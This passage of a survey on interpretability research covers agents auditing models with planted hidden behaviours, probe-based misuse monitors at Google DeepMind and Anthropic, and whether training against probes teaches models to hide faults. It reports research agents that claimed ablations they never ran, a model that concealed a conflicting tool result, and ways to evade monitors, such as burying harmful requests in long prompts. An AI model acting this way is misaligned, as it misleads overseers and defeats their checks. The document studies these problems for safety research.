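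The comparison with published work was unreliable. Claude could list the parts of GPT-2's name-completion circuit from memory. When the researchers mixed random noise into the experimental results, the agent's accuracy fell sharply only once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture. This shows that the agent used the results, but not how much it also relied on memory. Some of the published answers were doubtful too. Experts had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 ordinary passages.

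Researchers can check an AI's findings with more certainty when they planted the traits themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

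| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied openings from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the agent has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to activations. On the models easiest to audit, the interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools.

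Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this partly to a "tool-to-agent gap," in which a tool produces the right evidence but the agent doesn't use it well. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE evidence pointed to competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic coding questions. Steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions. The gap may narrow with more capable agents than Haiku 4.5, which is a small model.

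Verbalisers helped agents more clearly when they audited the model with a planted goal, which human teams had audited earlier. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data found the underlying motive in 12 to 15% of runs when they had natural language autoencoders, compared with less than 3% when they had other interpretability tools.

### Who checks the agent?

In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and computing power, and interventions can test the findings. Tan argues that the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting experiments rather than running them. Some agents claimed to have ablated components when their code contained no ablation. One "validated" a circuit by checking whether each component was on the agent's own list. A reader who saw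 only the final report would miss both problems.

Tan's group therefore built another agent, MechEvalAgent, to compare a project's code with its plan, rerun the experiments and test whether the findings extend to new cases. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used it on 30 projects: ten replications by AI agents, ten agent projects on open questions and ten sets of code written by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, often an ordinary software fault. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems human reviewers had found, plus 51 others. When it could not run the code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%.

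Tan acknowledges that nobody knows how to evaluate the evaluating agent. Human reviewers are an imperfect standard. If all 51 extra problems the agent reported are real, people found only 87 of 138, or 63%. If some are false alarms, the agent is less accurate than it seems, and someone has to check its findings. The reviewers rated the agent's assessments highly, but all three had co-written the study, and each project had only one reviewer.

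By late 2026, agents can carry out standard experiments, reproduce much of the published account of a known circuit and find some planted traits. They can also produce new claims, including the neuron descriptions in Goodfire's study and answers to open questions such as which circuits process sarcasm. But none of these studies documents a new mechanism that an agent discovered without human direction and that other researchers then confirmed. The models in the circuit study and *AuditBench* were more than a year old by December 2026, so newer agents would probably do better.

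### When the explainer is opaque too

A verbaliser gives a conclusion without showing how it got there, unlike a circuit, which a researcher can follow step by step. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given sentence, and that the verbaliser might infer things the activation does not contain. Its output is therefore best treated as a hypothesis.

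Training a verbaliser on the model under suspicion may also give it the same blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles that differ only in which model supplied their training activations. According to the forum post on the experiment, an oracle trained on a Taboo model's activations recovered very little of that model's secret word. This doesn't always happen. The autoencoder that helped agents find the planted goal started as a copy of the model they were auditing.

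The simplest way to check whether a verbaliser's answer came from the activations is to remove them and ask the same question again. If the answer doesn't change, there is no evidence that it came from the activations. Researchers can also compare two verbalisers, but *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found that an oracle and an autoencoder shared only a minority of concepts when they described the same activation.

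Checking an explanation with a method that works differently gives stronger evidence. In one safety test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on it. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91, active before the tool call, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

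Some claims about a model, such as that it believes it is being tested, can't be checked against anything observable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore varied conditions that should affect this belief. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing more often when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested, and generally less often when they made the prompts more realistic. This supports using the descriptions to compare situations, but not to measure how strongly a model holds the belief.

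These checks apply only to what a verbaliser reports. A model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger even when other interpretability methods can detect it, so a verbaliser's failure to mention a backdoor is not evidence that the model has none.

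## What does a product need from interpretability?

An interpretability method in a product has to do a customer's task better than the cheapest alternative, at an acceptable cost and delay, without making the model worse at its main job. It can do this without explaining anything, whereas a scientific claim about a network has to be true and becomes more valuable the more networks and inputs it covers.

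A result can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, the proofs by Wu and colleagues about networks that combine shuffles have no obvious commercial use. A probe that recognises requests for help with hacking can be valuable to a company even if nobody knows what the probe responds to, as long as it works on the company's traffic. The company may also have simpler alternatives, such as a list of forbidden words, an extra sentence in the system prompt, or a call to a small language model.

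Monitoring for misuse is the product use with the most detailed published evidence, and most of that evidence concerns probes.

### Why probes are cheap

A company can monitor for misuse by having a second language model check every conversation. If the second model is about as capable as the one it monitors, this could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A probe avoids most of that added cost because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed in order to answer, so the only extra computation is the probe's own.

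For a linear probe, that is one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work out the cost of a probe that reads 46 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate judge with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token (two per parameter), roughly 21,000 times as many.

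### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A probe catches 90% of the harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones:

- harmful requests flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- harmless requests flagged: 0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 99,999
- share of flags that are correct: 90 / 100,089 ≈ 0.09%

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, so a company that refused every flagged request would turn away almost 100,000 harmless requests to stop 90 harmful ones. For half the flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here because the probe classifies about 99% of requests correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would classify about 99.999% correctly.

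The probe is still useful as a first filter. If a costlier check examines only the flagged requests, it handles 1% of the traffic. Suppose this check catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

| Stage | Requests examined | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 10,000,000 | 90 | 99,999 |
| Costlier check | 100,089 | 81 | 100 |

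Nearly half of the final flags are correct, and a small team could read all 181 conversations. In practice the costlier check would probably make more mistakes than this, because the harmless requests that reach it are the ones that look suspicious. It also never receives the ten harmful requests that the probe missed. The company can lower the probe's threshold to catch more of them, but then has to pay to run the costlier check more often.

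### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because an attacker's request often resembles a security engineer's, and both resemble ordinary programming questions. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

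Common probe designs failed on long prompts. An attacker can hide a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains a 50-token harmful request, and each token in the request scores +5 while every other token scores −1. A probe that averages over the whole prompt gets about −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens gets +5 and detects the request.

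Taking the maximum can instead cause many false alarms, because such a prompt has almost 900,000 ten-token windows. If each harmless window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, about 59% of harmless prompts of this length would trigger an alarm.

The results show both failures. The researchers trained all the probes in this table on short prompts only:

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
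|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, highest weighted average in a short window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

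The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because almost all real requests are harmless. The selected probe's weighted error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. An attention probe that was also trained on long prompts had a weighted error of 2.38%, but it cost 22 times as much to train.

The disguised attacks are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story. The selected probe missed twice as many of these as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

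In a cascade with two thresholds, the probe clears prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. In tests, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

### Anthropic's probes for Claude

Anthropic uses probes to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% the size of the model they monitored.

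In the 2026 system, a linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier examines the exchange too. The final score gives the probe slightly more weight than the classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The table compares the system with three designs without a probe and shows computation relative to the oldest design. A serious breach is an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

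| Design | Computation | Traffic refused | Serious breaches found in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it saves computation. The design with a probe needs an eighth as much as the most efficient design without one, though it refuses slightly more traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that it was also the most robust, but the evidence for this is weak. A single breach in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 per million (at 95% confidence), which is higher than the oldest design's rate of 19 per million. None of the attacks on the new system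 drew detailed answers to all eight questions.

A service with 10 million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them at a refusal rate of just 0.05%. If only 100 of the 10 million were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. Nobody knows how many requests in live traffic are harmful, so a company has to use artificial attacks to estimate how many it misses.

The probe and the text classifier also tended to differ more in their mistakes than two text classifiers did. Combining them therefore worked better than combining two text classifiers, even though it used less compute.

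### Finding the harmful part of a long session

An agent can work through hundreds of harmless steps before a user asks for something harmful. If a monitor can detect where the harm begins, the company can stop that step and let the rest of the work continue.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for this purpose on Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads one layer. It carries a small memory from token to token, so its score for a command can depend on what the user asked for earlier. It was trained on about a million labelled parts of conversations, such as a single request or action.

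The researchers compared the probe with language models that judged each part in a single call. They set every monitor to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful parts, while Kimi K3, the best of the language models, caught 72.7%. The probe also raised false alarms on more of the harmless parts (10.8%, compared with 7.2%). The two were almost equal at detecting whether a session contained any harm (94.1% and 92.6%), so the probe's main advantage is in locating harm.

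The language models did better than the probe in two other tests. They were better at separating harmful single requests from harmless ones when few false alarms were allowed. They also flagged at most 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.56% for the probe, although they judged whole sessions while the probe scored every token.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. With the probe, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would resist an attacker who could learn from its alarms.

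The probe adds negligible computation, but it can still slow the service noticeably. The team ran Beam on four GPUs for 64 simultaneous users and held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the GPUs, the service produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth GPU for the probe, the drop in tokens per second was only 0.6%, but the company would need 25% more GPUs.

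### DeepMind's Applied Interpretability team

Google DeepMind set up a small team, Applied Interpretability, to make models safer in production by using their internals. Arthur Conmy runs it within Neel Nanda's interpretability group. DeepMind expected new members to spend about half their time on research and half on implementing existing methods. Among other projects, the team planned to help build the cyber-misuse probes for Gemini, and Conmy became one of the two lead authors on the study of those probes.

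The team has a rule that if a method that uses a model's internals can't beat a simple baseline, such as changing the system prompt, the researchers should switch to another problem and make the method's limitations known. This makes sense for a team that wants its methods used. But a scientist who wants to know how a network works would have no reason to drop the question because a better prompt solved the practical problem.

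A method can beat a baseline without being more accurate. Fine-tuning a model to act as a classifier can change its other behaviour, while a probe leaves the model unchanged, so the team might prefer a probe even if it made more mistakes. The team also accepts that probes don't translate a model's representations into terms people can understand, which many definitions of interpretability require.

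DeepMind says its team chooses projects by their expected value for the safety of artificial general intelligence, not by commercial incentives. Working on a commercial model still has a scientific drawback, because the team can't publish some details of Gemini.

### Reaching activations in a live service

Before the team could use a probe in Gemini, it needed access to the model's activations. Conmy and Gemini's safety staff had solved many of the infrastructure problems in an earlier project. Later projects can reuse that work, so they take less effort.

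On a small research model, a few lines of code can copy an activation as the model runs. Commercial services use serving engines, which are programs that run a model for many users at once as efficiently as possible. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) notes that existing tools for reading activations do not run inside these engines.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains why it is hard to add interpretability tools to a serving engine. The engine joins tokens from different requests into one long table. If three requests have five, three and four tokens, the engine may process a table of 12 rows, in which row 7 is the second token of the second request. A monitor that matches rows to the wrong request could flag the wrong user. The engine may also process a long prompt in several pieces and spread the model over several GPUs, each of which holds only part of a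 result. To save time, it may replay a fixed recording of GPU operations, which makes it difficult to insert steps that run only under certain conditions.

Engineers also have to decide what happens when a probe is slow. Khatri's software, an open-source library from the company Wrynx, can run a probe in the path of the response, where it can stop the response before the next token but may delay it. The software can also run the probe alongside the response, which adds no delay but means the user may receive harmful text before the alarm. For probes in the path, the engineer can set a time limit and choose whether the request continues or stops if the probe exceeds it. Researchers can ignore that choice in a paper, but in a product it determines whether a fault in the probe leaves the model unguarded or makes the service unavailable.

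### Goodfire's products

Goodfire sells interpretability to other companies. Its early product, Ember, let users steer Llama models with SAEs. Goodfire now promotes Silico, a platform for companies that train or fine-tune their own models. Customers must request access. According to Goodfire, Silico can find the causes of a model's errors, check its internal representations for faults and help change its behaviour. It includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. These are the company's claims, not measured results.

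With the move from Ember to Silico, Goodfire went from offering one technique to addressing a customer's whole problem. Ember was useful to people who already wanted to adjust features. Silico is meant for customers whose models fail and who may not care whether the fix involves an SAE, a probe or better training data.

The Japanese company Rakuten, for example, uses Goodfire's methods to detect personal data so that it doesn't pass private information to outside providers. According to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the notes to a podcast interview with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire, the detector has to mark individual tokens, work in both English and Japanese, and handle the odd ways a model splits text into tokens. Goodfire also couldn't train the detector on real customers' personal data, so it trained it on artificial examples, and the detector then had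 to work on real messages. A benchmark would rarely impose all these conditions at once.

Customers also use models far larger than those in most interpretability studies. To train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, Goodfire needed one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, collecting them would have taken about 347 days. Goodfire modified a serving engine so that it copied each activation to a spare area of GPU memory and kept running while separate processes moved the copies to ordinary memory and then to disk. Goodfire also ran the model on existing text, because a model can process many tokens of existing text at once but has to generate new text one token at a time.

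Goodfire reports a speed of 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, or about six hours for the whole job on ten such machines. The compressed data took up about 33 terabytes. The company then trained an SAE and showed that it could steer the model's chain of thought as the model wrote it. This is evidence that the engineering works at this scale, but it doesn't show that steering with the SAE's features would beat a good prompt.

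Investors have put a high price on this work. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced $150 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Later that year, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than four times that valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how their company's AI had caused security breaches that summer.

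In September Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and offered probes that detect it in real time. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards. As an independent assessor, Goodfire may therefore use methods in which it has a commercial interest. OpenAI's rules for the assessments cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

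### Discovery as a service

Goodfire also offers to extract scientific knowledge from its customers' models, which Sharkey and colleagues call "microscope AI". Its partners in this work include Arc Institute and Mayo Clinic.

In an early example, Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, co-wrote a study that extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster. It is fairly easy to check whether such teaching works in chess, because researchers can test players on positions that involve the concept before and after the lesson and see whether they choose better moves.

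Goodfire's best-known result in medicine concerns Alzheimer's disease. The company Prima Mente trained a model on epigenetic data, which describe chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering the DNA sequence. Goodfire says it examined this model and found a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs of disease. It calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data.

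The funding announcement gives no sample size, error rate or comparison with existing tests, so on its own it does not establish that the biomarkers would help patients. An intervention on the model could show that it relies on the signal, but the signal might still be an accident of the data. For example, if one clinic supplied most of the samples from patients and another most of the healthy ones, the model could have learned to recognise how each clinic handled its samples. Researchers would therefore have to measure the biomarker directly, without the model, in new people from other clinics, and account for age and other illnesses. A clinical test would then have to improve on existing ones, preferably by allowing earlier diagnosis.

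Discovery therefore has to meet both standards. A probe that responds to an accidental pattern can still be a good product as long as the pattern holds, but a biomarker has to reflect the disease itself.

### Research questions that came from products

Several of the problems that engineers met in these projects are also open scientific questions:

- **Can a probe learn from artificial examples and work on real ones?** With thresholds that flagged at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, Reflection AI's probe caught 92.1% of the harmful sessions in its artificial test data but only 72.7% of those from real use. Adding real examples to the training data helps, but privacy rules may forbid it, as in Rakuten's case.
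- **What kind of labels does a probe need?** Alfano and colleagues found that probes trained on labels for separate parts of a session located harm much better than probes trained on one label per session. The second kind were slightly better at recognising that a session contained harm somewhere.
- **When do SAE features help?** DeepMind found that ordinary probes beat SAE-based ones at detecting harmful intent, and Goodfire has sometimes had the same experience with customers' tasks. But *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that SAE-based probes did better than ordinary ones when little computation was available. With more computation, it recommends prompting the model with the monitoring task and probing the activations that result. Nobody has shown which differences between the tasks account for the conflict.
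- **What does a probe detect that a text classifier misses?** Anthropic's results show that the two make different mistakes, but not why. An answer could show whether the activations hold information about a user's intent that is hard to recover from the words.
- **Can a probe withstand deliberate evasion?** Attackers can search for wording that the probe misses, and a model might learn to change its own activations. The second danger becomes more serious if developers use probe scores as a training signal.
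- **Can one probe enforce many rules?** Reflection AI's probe works for one model and one policy on cyber misuse. The company wants probes that users can instruct in words, which would avoid training a new one for every policy.

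## Can interpretability guide training and remain a check?

A company can use a probe to block a model's bad answers, but it would usually prefer a model that doesn't produce them. Many faults begin in training, where developers have only loose control over what a model learns from each example. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), Tom McGrath describes the usual method as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the objective, and start again. McGrath gives the example of a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang. It improves at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate, and developers using ordinary training can't accept one change without the other. McGrath wants to split each update into parts with readable labels, such as SAE features, and let the developer choose which to keep. Goodfire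 calls this goal intentional design.

Goodfire presents guiding training as one of the two main uses of its platform. In the discussion of *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), which he wrote, Neel Nanda guesses that the best customers would be companies that fine-tune open models, because there are many of them and their needs are more specialised.

Fine-tuning can teach a model unwanted lessons much worse than slang. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. In the best-known case, a model trained to write code with hidden security holes then gave misaligned answers about ethics and history. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* that the model learned both a task (writing insecure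 code) and a persona (someone hiding the flaw) because every training example combined them. When researchers presented the same code as teaching material, the wider misalignment did not appear.

### Removing or adding a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a 2025 method by Casademunt and colleagues, blocks an unwanted concept while the model learns:

1. Researchers find a direction v, of length 1, that represents the concept in the model's activations.
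2. During fine-tuning, they remove that direction from each activation: h′ = h − (h·v)v. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), for example, h′ is (0, 4).
3. Training adjusts the weights as usual. Later layers receive no signal along v, so a solution that relies on it doesn't lower the loss.
4. After training, they switch the ablation off.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out two limits of ablation. Researchers have to know in advance which concept to remove, and nobody had predicted emergent misalignment. Ablation also deletes everything along the direction v, including information the model needs for the task.

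Their alternative, GRASP, starts with an ordinary fine-tune. For each weight matrix, they calculate the strongest single pattern in the change, which consists of an output direction u and an input direction v. They then discard the fine-tuned model and start again, this time subtracting that pattern from every update g:

g′ = g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

This keeps whatever the original model had stored along the pattern but stops fine-tuning from adding to it. In a 32-billion-parameter model, GRASP removed all the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth. The method assumes the unwanted behavior is the strongest pattern in the update, which is plausible for a persona present in every example but not for a fault that comes from a few of them.

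In preventative steering, the opposite of ablation, researchers add a steering vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. For example, if the training data is full of flattery, a flattery vector already makes the model flatter users, so training changes the weights less to produce flattery. The trait should then weaken when the vector is removed.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* on three models, which they fine-tuned to flatter users or to hallucinate (state invented facts). Without steering, the fine-tuned models scored 89 to 100% for the trait. With the strongest steering, flattery scores fell to 28%, 60% and 76%, but hallucination scores stayed between 70% and 95%.

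The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the three models' compliance rates fell from 61% to 22%, 72% to 4%, and 91% to 6%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently damaged refusals, so the steering may mostly have prevented that damage. With the flattery vector, safety benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether models had become safer. On one of them, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmful requests rose slightly, from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge and coherence scores showed little sign of these side effects. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small differences are uncertain.

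### Goodfire's hallucination work

A probe can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this approach at Goodfire to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B. Checking a claim about, say, a historical figure usually requires a web search, which is too slow and expensive to repeat throughout training. The researchers therefore paid for the checking once and trained probes to imitate the results:

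1. Gemma answered factual questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the claims in its answers and checked them with web searches.
2. The researchers trained one probe to locate claims and another to estimate whether a claim was false. Two more learned to judge whether a correction or a retraction had fixed the problem.
3. During reinforcement learning, whenever the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, correct or retract it.
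4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma read the response, and a probe on the copy's activations scored it.

The reward was a product of three scores:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

A response that scored well on the probe but made no sense therefore received little reward. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search, roughly 90 times as much.

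The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The trained model making fewer errors on its own accounted for 10 percentage points of that reduction. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer as Gemma wrote it, which made later errors less likely, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. The system also generated 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one. A customer who deployed the trained model without the probes would get only the 10% reduction.

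Gemma made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not achieve that reduction by making fewer claims. But much of the system's benefit doesn't require training, since the original Gemma had roughly 30% fewer hallucinations with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final grades, so the probes could have learned some of its mistakes without reducing the measured improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

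### Why critics object

In March 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". The argument has five steps:

1. Training reinforces any change that improves the score, however the change achieves this.
2. There are two ways to silence a detector. The model can stop the behaviour, or it can keep the behaviour and represent it in a form that the detector misses.
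3. Hiding the behaviour may be easier. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* considers a probe for reward hacking, which may depend on circuits throughout the model while the probe reads a single direction. Rotating one representation slightly takes less training than rebuilding those circuits.
4. Both outcomes leave the detector silent, so its silence no longer shows which one occurred.
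5. Developers may have no other detector to turn to. If they train against bad outputs, they can still look for problems in the written reasoning or the activations. If they train against the activations too, any remaining problem may be hidden there as well.

A small calculation shows what the fourth step costs an auditor. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain fault, and an independent detector would find the fault 90% of the time, with no false alarms. If the detector finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

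(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 2.4%.

If training would have stopped the detector from firing whether or not the fault remained, the chance stays at 20%. The developer may have fixed the model but can no longer use the detector to show it.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts this argument entirely but still supports research on the technique. It offers human compassion as a precedent. People feel bad when they merely believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to something inside the brain's learned model of the world.

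### Goodfire's reply

McGrath agrees that simple versions of the technique fail, because the model learns to evade the probe. Goodfire calls its remedy "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation calculates how training should change each weight). The hallucination work follows this principle by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training can influence the reward only through the text it writes, so rotating its own activations cannot by itself raise the reward.

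That blocks the shortcut in the third step of the objection, but the model could take another by learning to write text that makes a false correction look true to the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues found no sign that this had become the easier solution, but they accept that more training might change that.

The researchers also ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations and found that the probes chose repairs about as well as before. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, describes this as encouraging evidence that training need not ruin interpretability as a check. But the probes read a frozen copy of the model during training, so the model was never rewarded for changing its own activations. The result supports this design but doesn't show that probes would keep working under one that did reward such changes.

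To address the wider problem of independent evidence, McGrath suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs. Developers could reserve activation oracles and research agents for a thorough test before release, when they can use more compute. McGrath concedes that many tools share assumptions about how models represent information, so one change could defeat several of them, and that all these solutions still need extensive testing.

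*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* leaves open whether Goodfire's broader plan escapes the objection. Choosing which parts of an update to apply is different from penalising a model for bad thoughts, but it still puts training pressure on the tool that labels the parts.

### How much pressure can these methods take?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks any method that uses a model's internals in training will break under enough training pressure. It is most hopeful about nudging a model towards one of two available solutions. Nanda, who leads the team, explains that training tends to favour the easiest solution. When a model can do the task in an acceptable way, the intervention only has to make the bad solution harder than the good one, but it has to be extremely robust if the model can do the task only by defeating it.

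Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, show the promise and the limit of such nudges. They compared a normal Llama 3.1 8B with a copy that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice. They found 20 SAE features that caused misalignment when strengthened in the normal model and reduced it when weakened in the misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the normal model again, adding a penalty whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction.

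Penalising the same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad advice and for insecure code. Averaged over six subjects, a strong penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93% and raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. The models still gave the bad advice they had been trained to give almost as reliably as before. The trade-off was better than with preventative steering or with inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts to openly request the bad behaviour.

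These results came from one pass through the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. It also returned when the researchers froze every layer after the one they were monitoring, so the model could bypass the penalty without changing those layers. The researchers then searched the monitored layer again and found new features that could also control misalignment. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower, which suggests that the model had bypassed the original penalty by using other features in the same layer.

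### Do probes still work afterwards?

Nanda is more worried about probes that developers keep retraining as the model trains than about frozen ones. A new probe may still be able to read a model that defeats a frozen probe, but repeatedly retraining the probe could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tests this concern.

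The researchers used two models that readily answered harmful requests and a third, Qwen3-14B, that often gave false answers under pressure. At each step, a model wrote responses and a probe gave each token a score z, which was positive for harmful or dishonest text. The penalty for the token was

max(0, 1 + z),

so a score of 2 cost 3 points and a score of −1 or less cost nothing. Unlike in Goodfire's design, training could use the probe to calculate which changes to the model's activations would lower the penalty. A second term kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

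Frozen probes failed as the critics predict. The penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probes after every step, harmfulness fell substantially and Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. They then trained new linear probes from scratch on the finished models:

| Property and model | AUROC of a new probe, original model | AUROC of a new probe, trained model |
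|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, Llama 3 8B without refusals | 0.89 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Dishonesty, Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

These properties therefore remained readable under this method, even with repeated updates. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) had studied the same question for toxic language, and the newer paper describes its findings as consistent with those results.

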